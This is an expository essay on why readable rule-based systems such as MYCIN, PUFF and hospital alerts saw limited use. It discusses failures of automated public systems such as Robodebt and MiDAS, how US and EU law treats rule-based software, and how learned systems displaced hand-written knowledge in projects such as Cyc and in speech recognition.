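In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN's developers attribute its disuse mostly to inconvenience. People often blame fear of lawsuits and distrust of machines, and the developers' less detailed account in *Major Lessons from This Work* gives this some support. There, Buchanan and Shortliffe write that a physician who doesn't understand the alternatives to a treatment may be legally negligent, and they mention professional pride.

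According to that account, the team could have tested MYCIN in a clinic with fairly little extra work, but decided against it because they expected doctors to find the program unacceptable "for mundane reasons". Because the team acted on a predicted rejection rather than an actual one, there is no direct evidence of how much liability or distrust would have mattered.

Studies had shown that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choices. Those who did want advice could phone a specialist. To consult MYCIN instead, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to its questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and a consultation could have taken half an hour or an hour when that machine was busy.

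The doctor also couldn't begin by describing the patient, because MYCIN asked the questions. A doctor who knew the decisive fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. The developers chose this design partly to avoid the hard problem of getting a computer to understand free text.

Other obstacles to using MYCIN in clinics came from the project rather than from doctors. Its infectious-disease experts, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford. Agencies with a clinical mission wanted a finished product, other agencies would pay only for computer science, and no one funded the medical side after the first three years. Running MYCIN on the kind of computer hospitals owned would have required rewriting it. The researchers had also found flaws in its design and preferred to work on them in a new system.

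Within five years of the freeze, third-generation cephalosporins had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN had no rules for these new antibiotics. Anyone could still have read its rules and seen why its advice was out of date.

### What physicians said they wanted

The developers had assumed that doctors would reject any program that couldn't explain itself. To check, they surveyed 146 physicians in 1980 (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*). Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who hadn't. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 to +2.

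The physicians rated a program's ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, followed by its availability at any time and place, at 1.14. They rated "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" at −0.45, so they were more willing to accept mistakes than unexplained advice.

The survey is also weak evidence against the popular explanation. On average, the physicians thought it slightly unlikely that consultation programs would cause serious legal and ethical problems or threaten a doctor's self-image, but they expected patients to blame the programs for errors. The sample leans toward enthusiasts and people close to Stanford, and only 41% of the doctors contacted outside the course replied. Doctors in private practice were less optimistic than academics. This matters because the developers had come to think that doctors outside universities were the ones who needed MYCIN.

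MYCIN met the first requirement but not the second. Its explanations could make a doctor more willing to act on its advice, but they couldn't help if the doctor gave up before receiving that advice.

The physicians rated "should demand little effort" at only 0.35, one of the lower scores in the survey, while 29 researchers who weren't physicians rated it at 1.19. The questionnaire asked about an imaginary program, and it is easy to be patient with a program you don't have to use. Teach and Shortliffe seem to have recognised this, because their first recommendation to designers is to change clinical practice as little as possible, ideally by replacing something that doctors already do. Explanation is part of their second recommendation.

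### Two programs that doctors did use

The same research group had a chance to act on that recommendation with ONCOCIN, a descendant of MYCIN that advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials. Stanford's oncology clinic began using it in May 1981. Written trial protocols already specified most of the treatment, which gave the developers a ready source of rules. Doctors already filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit, so ONCOCIN put the flow sheet on a screen and worked out its recommendation while the doctor entered the data. This took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced the paper form, and doctors needed only half an hour of training.

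*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes the doctors' complaints once they had the program. They disliked being interrupted with extra questions, so the team moved those questions to a later part of the form and made them optional. They also disliked having to justify trivial dose changes, such as rounding to a convenient pill size, so the team set ranges within which no justification was needed. A small printer that produced the progress note immediately made the program more attractive, because it saved the doctor from dictating one.

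ONCOCIN was convenient, but it also displayed a short justification for each recommended dose, so we can't tell from its use how much convenience and readability each contributed. Its success was also limited. It covered few patients at first, and it relied on a data manager who was on hand whenever the program ran, a role the developers considered crucial.

PUFF, the more informative case, interpreted breathing tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983). The researchers built it by replacing MYCIN's medical rules with rules about lungs. The laboratory's computer already held the measurements, so nobody had to type them in. PUFF drafted a report, which a lung specialist checked, edited if necessary and signed.

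The laboratory started using PUFF in 1979. By 1983 the program was handling about ten patients a day and had interpreted more than 4,000 cases, and the specialists accepted about 85% of its reports unchanged. Most of their edits only added a comparison with the patient's earlier visits, which PUFF could not represent. In a test on 144 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed closely with those of an outside specialist 89% of the time, compared with 92% for the specialist who had helped write the rules.

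The version of PUFF that went into daily use was harder to inspect than the one that stayed in the laboratory. To run PUFF on the hospital's own computer, the team rewrote its rules as procedures in BASIC, an ordinary programming language. The hospital's staff could then maintain the program themselves, but Aikins and colleagues say that knowledge is much easier to modify as rules than when it is embedded in code. After the translation, a change made in one version was sometimes hard to make in the other. The hospital version also ran without any dialogue, so doctors could not type WHY.

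Specialists could still govern PUFF in practice, because they saw every report next to the measurements and knew enough to spot a bad one. PUFF's approach later moved to the personal computer. Fallat, Hsu and colleagues (1989), one of whom had worked on PUFF, patented an apparatus for diagnosing lung disease that includes such a computer. Their patent, *Pulmonary diagnostic system*, describes Micropuff, a program that applies rules to breathing-test results.

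### Rules that interrupt

If-then rules did eventually reach hospital wards in large numbers, as alerts. An alert is a rule in the electronic record system that warns a doctor or nurse when its conditions hold, for instance when someone orders two drugs that interact badly. The system checks the record automatically and displays the warning on the screen, so nobody has to consult the rule.

The Mayo Clinic's alert system operates on a much larger scale than MYCIN did. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch et al., 2025) reports 51 million alert events in the clinic's hospitals between January and June 2023. These came from about 3,125 distinct alerts, about 1,500 of which could interrupt the user. Most events either never appeared on a screen or appeared without requiring a response.

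Staff dismissed most of the interruptive alerts. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and staff overrode those about 95% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for the rest. These figures exclude warnings about drug interactions and allergies, but staff override those no less often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts across different health systems, with a median of 87%.

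Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and the second was that they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did what they said, many of them were following the warning while still prescribing the drug.

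High override rates aren't inevitable either. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that physicians accepted 71% to 78% of medication alerts in a sample of more than 46,000, depending on the type of visit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that doctors accepted an alert about painkillers in 1,479 of 2,361 cases. The alert appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs, and doctors overrode it more often for patients who had taken them before.

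Mayo's worst alerts fail for mundane reasons. One asks doctors to verify a new patient's home medications, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and physicians share that job, and the alert appears whenever a physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished. Another, about suicidal thoughts, is triggered by old diagnoses such as depression on the patient's problem list, when it should use the reason for admission. Both rules are easy to read but fit poorly into clinical work.

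### Rules that fail quietly

Adam Wright and colleagues looked for alerts that had stopped working properly at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a US health agency's summary of their 2016 study, notes that such faults often go undetected. The researchers found the first by accident when an alert failed to behave as expected during a demonstration, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*. They then reviewed 201 alerts and found three more faults.

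The first fault concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. A rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid of anyone who had taken the drug for a year. Then someone changed the drug's internal identification number in another system, and nobody updated the rule. The rule stopped working for patients who were new to the drug. Patients already taking amiodarone could still trigger the reminder, so the number of reminders would have fallen gradually. ThinkReliability, a firm that analyses accidents, dates the failure to 2009 and its discovery to February 2013.

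In the second case, someone accidentally edited a rule about lead tests for children, and the system stopped suggesting the tests. In the third, a software upgrade set off a burst of false alerts. In the last, a fault in an outside drug-classification service caused an alert to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one. Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had seen malfunctions at their own institutions, and 65% saw at least one a year on average.

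*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later described nine more cases of false or missing alarms from several organisations. A common cause was a list that included routes by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body, such as a cream on the skin.

The amiodarone rule looked like a sensible sentence with a number in it. A reader could find the fault only by knowing that the number no longer referred to amiodarone. The Mayo team met an even clearer example when an alert about isolating infectious patients suddenly became much more frequent in April 2023. The hospital's panel of more than thirty experts didn't recognise the alert. Technical staff checked it and found no logical error and no change to the software. The change was in the hospital, which had just ended universal masking for COVID-19.

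These cases support a limited version of the claim for readable rules. Once someone noticed a problem, investigators could usually say exactly what had gone wrong, and the amiodarone fix was to update one code. But readability didn't help anyone notice the problems. At Mayo, a graph of how often each alert appeared revealed the problem, and one could draw the same graph for a neural network.

### When typing stopped being the obstacle

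Inconvenience cannot fully explain why clinics rarely used consultation programs, because most of it later went away. About fifteen years after their 1978 survey of the field, Szolovits and Pauker wrote in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that the lack of usable patient data was perhaps the greatest limitation on medical advice programs, and they expected it to last at least another decade. The US government then spent tens of billions of dollars pushing hospitals to adopt electronic records, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Computing power is no longer an obstacle either, since a phone could now run MYCIN. Yet hospitals filled their record systems with single-purpose alerts rather than rule-based consultation programs.

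One of the developers' original reasons still holds. Doctors who are content with their own prescribing have little reason to consult a program, even a fast one. There are at least three other possible reasons: the programs were brittle, they were expensive to keep up to date, and they covered too little.

Brittleness means that a program fails badly just outside the situations its developers had in mind. As a prank, the computer scientist John McCarthy once described to MYCIN a sample of amniotic fluid from a male patient, and the program accepted it. Aikins and colleagues note that in real cases, MYCIN's results often suffered because it contained no knowledge of the patient's other diseases. Szolovits and Pauker explain why this is hard to fix with rules that link diseases to findings. If one disease raises the level of a substance in the blood and another lowers it, a patient with both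 may have a normal result, but no sensible developer would write a rule linking either disease to a normal result. Doctors create such combinations on purpose, because they often use treatment to counteract a disease's effects.

Upkeep was a serious problem for MYCIN, as the new antibiotics showed. It is a weaker explanation for why later programs were rarely used, since hospitals have committees and analysts who maintain thousands of alerts. But most alerts work independently, whereas MYCIN's rules fed into one another, and the work of maintaining a program of that kind probably grows much faster.

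Narrow scope limited a program's use when a doctor had to decide whether to run it. MYCIN covered blood infections and meningitis, so it was useful only to a doctor who already suspected one of them and thought to use it. Buchanan and Shortliffe themselves say it wouldn't have been cost-effective for such a small part of medicine. PUFF was even narrower, but specialists used it every day because it was run for every patient who took a breathing test.

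Making the programs broader, the obvious remedy, also tended to make them more brittle. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reported that as a rule-based system grows, new knowledge often interferes with existing knowledge in unexpected ways that are hard to repair. This is the failure of semantic modularity that Heckerman and Horvitz described. Schwartz and colleagues thought that even internal medicine was probably too broad to capture in rules. They pointed out that rule-based programs had succeeded mainly outside medicine, in jobs such as finding faults in telephone lines, where the range of problems is limited and a missed fault does less harm than a missed disease.

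This seems the best explanation of why rule-based consultants stayed rare after the typing problem was solved. But it rests on the judgement of people who built such systems. No one ran the trial that would settle the question, which would test a broad, well-maintained rule-based program connected to a modern hospital record.

### Learned tools in the same record

Hospitals have been willing to adopt tools that give doctors much less to read. Epic, which sells the record system Mayo uses, added a model to its software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals turned on the model. It calculated a score every 15 minutes from data already in the record, so staff didn't have to do anything until an alert appeared.

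The original version of Epic's model used a simple method, a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient measurements and converts the total to a probability. A hospital could in principle have inspected such a formula, but Epic treated the model as proprietary. In Jenna Burrell's classification of opacity, the obstacle was mainly secrecy and only to a small degree the method.

Imaging software has spread by a similar route, because scans are already digital and a program can read them without anyone typing in data. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration said it had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, and most of those on its list were for radiology. Authorisation lets a company sell a product but doesn't show how many hospitals use it.

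PUFF, the alerts and the sepsis model were very different as software, but each used data the hospital already collected and delivered its output during existing work. Hospitals adopted them for that reason, whether or not anyone could follow how they produced their results. The results could be checked in different ways. Lung specialists compared each of PUFF's reports with the measurements, and Mayo kept logs of its alerts. A hospital that stores its sepsis scores can compare them with the patients who later developed sepsis, and so measure how often the model misses the condition even though its formula is secret. The amiodarone rule in Boston was readable, but it kept failing for more than three years because nobody was comparing its reminders with the patients who should have had them.

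## How readable rules have fared in public administration and law

Hospital staff can override a bad alert, and usually do, but a person who receives a government debt notice can't dismiss it. Public benefits are therefore a harder test of whether institutions act on rules they can read. Between July 2015 and November 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt raised debts using a calculation simple enough to state in one sentence. It spread a person's income for a tax year evenly over the year and treated any gap between the result and what the person had reported while on benefits as an overpayment.

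The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the department used the scheme to pursue supposed overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year.

### A year's income divided by 26

A small example shows how the calculation, income averaging, goes wrong. Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. Each half-year has 13 fortnights, so the person earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second. Suppose the full benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, and every dollar earned above 100 in a fortnight reduces it by 50 cents. (These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) The person truthfully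 reports no income from January to June and is entitled to the full benefit for that whole period.

Averaging spreads the 26,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights, which makes 1,000 dollars in each. The person now appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight on benefits. The supposed overpayment is

$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 5{,}850$$

dollars, when the true debt is zero.

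Suppose a second person earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year, claimed the same benefit from January to June, and reported no income. That person does owe 5,850 dollars. Both people had the same annual income and filed the same reports, so no formula using only those numbers can tell them apart. The department would have needed payslips or bank records for each fortnight.

Averaging is therefore right for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits don't have them. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy that the method was least suitable for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging was a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

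### Who saw the error

People could find the flaw in Robodebt's income averaging without access to the department's software. Whiteford warned about it in 2017 and recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, the member of parliament Wilkie (2023) describes going to the Ombudsman and the responsible ministers as early as 2016, after hearing from distressed constituents. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous first-tier decisions against averaging by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had the power to overturn debts, as well as several inquiries by oversight agencies.

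The scheme continued anyway. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. The government took until November 2019 to announce that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. By then it had raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly 4,000 dollars per person.

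The commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful, and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The report also harshly criticised some of the bodies that should have protected the public, including the Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's office (barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*).

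Robodebt easily passes the tests of inspection and prediction. Anyone who knew the rule could work out which claimants it would wrong and by how much. Yet correction took more than four years, and accountability took longer. The commission made 57 recommendations and, in a sealed chapter, referred people for possible civil or criminal action. Although the faulty step was known exactly, Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complex to set up and preferred an increase in welfare payments, SBS reported.

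### A faulty data import in Michigan

Robodebt's flaw was in the rule itself, but an automated benefits system can also fail because of bad data. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. When the state reviewed some of them, it found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate applies only to cases the computer decided, not to every fraud finding the agency made (Associated Press, 2017).

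Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the state falsely accused at least 20,000 residents of fraud, and that the system, MiDAS, often made accusations without all the information it needed. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained point to a fault in importing data into the $47 million system. A careful reader could have approved every one of the fraud criteria and still missed this fault, as with the amiodarone alert in Boston.

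The state's auditor general found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Staff weren't checking the accusations, because the system's designers had built it to run without human oversight, Bridge Michigan reports. In the fall of 2015, about two years after the system began making findings, the agency said employees would start to double-check them. A review of finished cases, rather than a reading of the rules, exposed the scale of the problem.

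### Kroll on inscrutability

If officials can ignore a rule that everyone understands, perhaps the technology matters less than the people running it. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error. Somebody chose the system for a purpose and judged it good enough, and outsiders can demand the reasons for that judgement even when they can't follow how the system works. When they don't get an answer, Kroll attributes this to the power that those who control the system have over those it affects.

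Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system without explaining each of its outputs. Intensional understanding comes from knowing how the system was designed, including who set the requirements, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll's example is the news organization ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. The audit found that the tool wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Both methods work on learned systems, and both would have caught the error in Robodebt. Its designers would have had to explain why they thought an annual total could stand in for fortnightly income.

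According to Kroll, systems can also become opaque when the necessary data are available but the authorities fail to act on them. This describes what happened in Australia, but "opaque" seems the wrong word, because Whiteford and the tribunal members understood why the scheme produced false debts. Either they lacked the power to stop it or those who had the power were unwilling to use it, and a more readable rule would not have changed that.

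Kroll concedes that it is generally hard to understand how learned systems work, but treats this as a choice by whoever deploys them and proposes calling the use of inadequate technology malpractice. This puts responsibility in the right place, but it doesn't give the missing facts to an investigator who arrives after the choice has been made.

Readable rules are most valuable at that point. Because the method was known, the commission could condemn it for the whole scheme at once, and anyone can redo the calculation for a single claimant. Suppose the department had instead trained a neural network on past cases to estimate overpayments, and the network had learned something close to averaging. Investigators could test it on invented claimants who differ only in when they earned their money, and might discover that it assigns debts to people who worked for half the year. They would then know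 how it behaves on the cases they tried, but they would have much more trouble showing which step produced the error or that they had found every group it affected.

A court might not need to know the step, however. An estimate is poor evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight, whether it comes from dividing annual income by 26 or from a neural network. A tribunal could reject a debt supported only by such an estimate without examining the system. A readable rule therefore helps more with finding and fixing an error than with deciding whether one person owes money.

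The readable rule did not make the inquiry quick either. The government produced more than 958,000 documents, and the commission held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses, according to the introduction and preface in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Understanding the averaging rule did not require all that evidence. Holmes wanted to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" could become part of a government debt scheme, and found many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Questions about who knew, who decided and who kept quiet would be just as laborious to answer if the system were a neural network.

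### What a clinician can review

American medical-device law gives some weight to whether people can check a recommendation, but it doesn't require written rules. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device and so isn't regulated as one. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, the fourth of which is that it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

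The current interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month. The agency recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose and intended users, identifying its inputs, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data, and the results of clinical studies. The output should also give the professional relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. The guidance lists machine learning among the acceptable approaches, so developers don't have to make every step of the computation readable.

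Two of the agency's examples show what counts:

- A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, the details of its training and validation data, or the key variables behind a recommendation.
- A program ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. It also fails, because the doctor can't get the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

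The second program needn't contain a learned component. Neither program provides information that would help a doctor disagree with it. In principle, the developers of the mammogram program could provide that information without replacing their trained model with rules.

The FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. People who have to act fast are also more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it consists of one readable rule. MYCIN could explain each of its questions, but a similar program for suspected meningitis might well fail the criterion for the same reason.

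Other software remains a device because of its inputs. Anything that analyzes a medical image fails the first criterion, however clear its reasoning. The 2026 guidance is fairly permissive about less urgent advice based on ordinary records. For example, a program might recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

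The exemption depends on what the software enables a professional to do, so a developer can meet the criterion with a good explanation even if nobody reads it. Drug-interaction warnings can qualify, although doctors in many hospitals override most of them.

### When a rule counts as AI

European law draws its main boundary at inference. The EU's AI Act applies to a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, an explanatory passage, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it also counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI techniques, even though people often write the rules in those approaches.

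The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) is meant to separate AI systems from simpler software. It counts systems that draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by experts as AI, including early expert systems for medical diagnosis, so MYCIN would qualify. It excludes programs that follow fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling, such as a database query, and simple predictors, such as one that always forecasts the historical average. The guidelines don't mention Robodebt, but dividing a year's income by 26 and applying a benefit formula looks very much like basic data processing, so it would probably fall outside the AI Act.

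The boundary is unclear. If a programmer rewrote the averaging rule for an inference engine like MYCIN's, the result might count as an AI system, but claimants would receive the same false debts. The guidelines also refer in passing to "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the expert systems that count as AI. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), written by lawyers for Data Protection Report, criticizes the examples, then in draft, for having no obvious underlying logic and magnifying the recital's contradictions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

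The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the definition unchanged. When developers build a high-risk AI system without training a model, the amendment applies data-quality requirements only to the data used to test it. The Act classifies deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits as a high-risk use. Duties in that category now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to a guide to the amendment that is also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

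Excluding simple rule-based systems from AI regulation makes sense if the aim is to address problems peculiar to AI and other laws still apply to the excluded systems. EU data-protection law, for instance, gives people rights to see and correct their personal data. But a system's simplicity is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, in *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, examined 163 automated decision-making systems in the New South Wales government. Three-fifths of those that counted as high-risk under the state's own AI assessment framework did not meet the EU's definition of AI.

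After the Robodebt report, the computer scientist Anton van den Hengel said the scheme had used no AI, only human decisions applied at scale, according to GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*. The commission recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making, as The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports. This remedy didn't depend on whether the scheme used AI, because such a body could examine an averaging formula as readily as a neural network.

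## Why learned systems overtook designed ones

Robodebt's averaging rule could be written in one sentence, but most of what people now ask of AI is harder to put into words. Almost anyone can recognize a dog in a photograph or follow a mumbled sentence on the phone, but nobody has written a list of rules that does either well. Learned systems don't need such a list, which is the main reason they displaced so many designed ones.

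### What it costs to write knowledge down

People who built expert systems struggled to get knowledge out of specialists and into a program, a problem they called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Clancey found at Stanford that specialists can't state everything they know. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted that even the explicit knowledge in programs like MYCIN often doesn't specify where it stops applying.

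Every rule also takes somebody's time, and later rules tend to take more of it because they have to fit with the earlier ones. A program with $n$ rules has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might interfere, so ten times as many rules means about a hundred times as many pairs.

XCON configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which had tried and failed to do the job with conventional software. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But after seven years it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that the program was becoming harder to change. Its rules formed 19 million pairs, and although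 the rules in most pairs didn't affect each other, maintainers had to know which ones did.

DEC responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and it isn't obvious that a learned system would have served DEC better. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. When DEC brought out a new cabinet, its engineers presumably knew the dimensions from the start, whereas a model trained on past orders would have had no examples of it. XCON is good evidence that rules are expensive to maintain, but it only weakly supports the idea that learning always solves the problem.

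### Twelve minutes per piece of common sense

Cyc was a much more ambitious attempt to overcome the bottleneck by hand. Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began it in 1984 to write down common sense, including facts too obvious for any encyclopedia. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives two examples: you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts.

By 1995 the team had spent a person-century and entered about a million such axioms. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is only 12 minutes per axiom, including time spent on tools, but the program would need a great many axioms. Lenat planned for a million to "prime the pump", so that from the mid-1990s the program could gather more through machine learning and by understanding text. Almost thirty years later, Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the total at tens of millions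 of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years. Hiring more people didn't help much, because larger teams generally got less done.

Lenat and Marcus describe how the extraction worked. A team member would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows whose head is meant. Readers know because horses have heads and barns don't. The team member would then generalize this as far as possible, to "animals have heads", and write down that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. All of these rules have exceptions, so Cyc treats them as true by default.

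The Cyc team also ran into some of MYCIN's difficulties. Cyc's axioms originally carried numerical certainty factors, but Lenat found that this became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team replaced most of the numbers with statements that one assertion is more likely than another, and tied each assertion to the contexts in which it holds. For instance, the axiom about noses doesn't apply in total darkness.

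Reasoning with all this knowledge was slow. Cyc had a general theorem prover, a program that could in principle derive an answer to any question from the axioms. But more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc relies instead on over 1,100 specialized reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. If Cyc is still too slow at a new job, the team shows its chain of reasoning to human experts and asks how they would shorten it, which brings back the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, this time for ways to reason faster.

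Cyc is very easy to inspect because it can print every step behind an answer, with the source of each fact and rule. But other methods took over much of the work it was meant for. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) lists machine translation, grammar correction and speech understanding among the original uses of Cyc in which AI has advanced greatly, largely because of neural networks. In 1995 Lenat claimed that word statistics could not tell a program who "they" are in the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Language models, trained to predict text, now resolve such pronouns routinely. Cyc is still running, and Chaudhri and colleagues still want a shared store of knowledge that people can check, but built from open modules by a wider community.

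### Why cheaper computers favor learning

Training a neural network avoids most of this labor. People don't have to state the knowledge, because the examples contain it implicitly. They also don't have to work out how the parts interact, because each adjustment during training depends on the error of the whole network's output, and so takes account of the current values of all the other numbers. This interdependence is nearly the opposite of semantic modularity, the property that Heckerman and Horvitz showed MYCIN's rules lack. The parts still depend on one another, but people no longer have to keep track of how. For the same reason, the numbers mean little when read one at a time.

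Computation also gets cheaper over time, while an expert's hour does not. If the price of a given amount of computation halves every two years, it falls about a thousandfold in twenty. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that AI researchers have mostly worked as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

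### Speech: from grammar to counting

When IBM set up a speech recognition group in 1972, its management concluded that the group would need the help of linguists, Jelinek (2009) recalls. Fred Jelinek became known for a different approach. Given a recording $A$, the program looks for the sequence of words $W$ that makes

$$p(A \mid W) \times p(W)$$

as large as possible. One factor is how likely those words are to produce that sound, and the other is how likely anyone is to say them at all. Both can be estimated from data. For $p(W)$, a simple method is to predict each word from the two before it by counting. Suppose "going to" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "going to rain" 20 times. Then "rain" has a probability of 2% after "going to". If "reign" never occurs there, the program will prefer "rain", without any rule about grammar or weather.

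According to myl (2010), in *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics*, such models do not represent sentence structure, and Jelinek's favorite adjective for them was "moronic". In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore, who had trained in formal grammars, remembers hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and feeling sure that the approach couldn't be useful.

Carnegie Mellon's Harpy was the most successful system in a speech recognition competition that the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, according to Dennis Klatt's 1977 review. Harpy understood 95% of its test sentences, compared with 44% for the system built by the firm BBN. The gap overstates the difference, because BBN's test allowed many more possible sentences. Harpy combined a hand-written grammar and hand-written pronunciations into one large network, then searched it for the path that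 best fitted the sound, so it won largely through search over human knowledge. Sutton dates the victory of statistics to this competition, but statistical training came to dominate the field later.

The statistical systems dropped hand-written grammar but kept a pronunciation dictionary and the division into a model of sounds and a model of word sequences. Deep learning systems kept this structure at first. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep neural network to score the sounds, which cut the error rate on a test of telephone conversations from 27.4% of words to 18.5%. Later systems used a single network that learned to turn sound into text. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022 and trained on 680,000 hours of audio, has no pronunciation dictionary, though its designers still convert the sound into a chart of energy at different frequencies before the network receives it.

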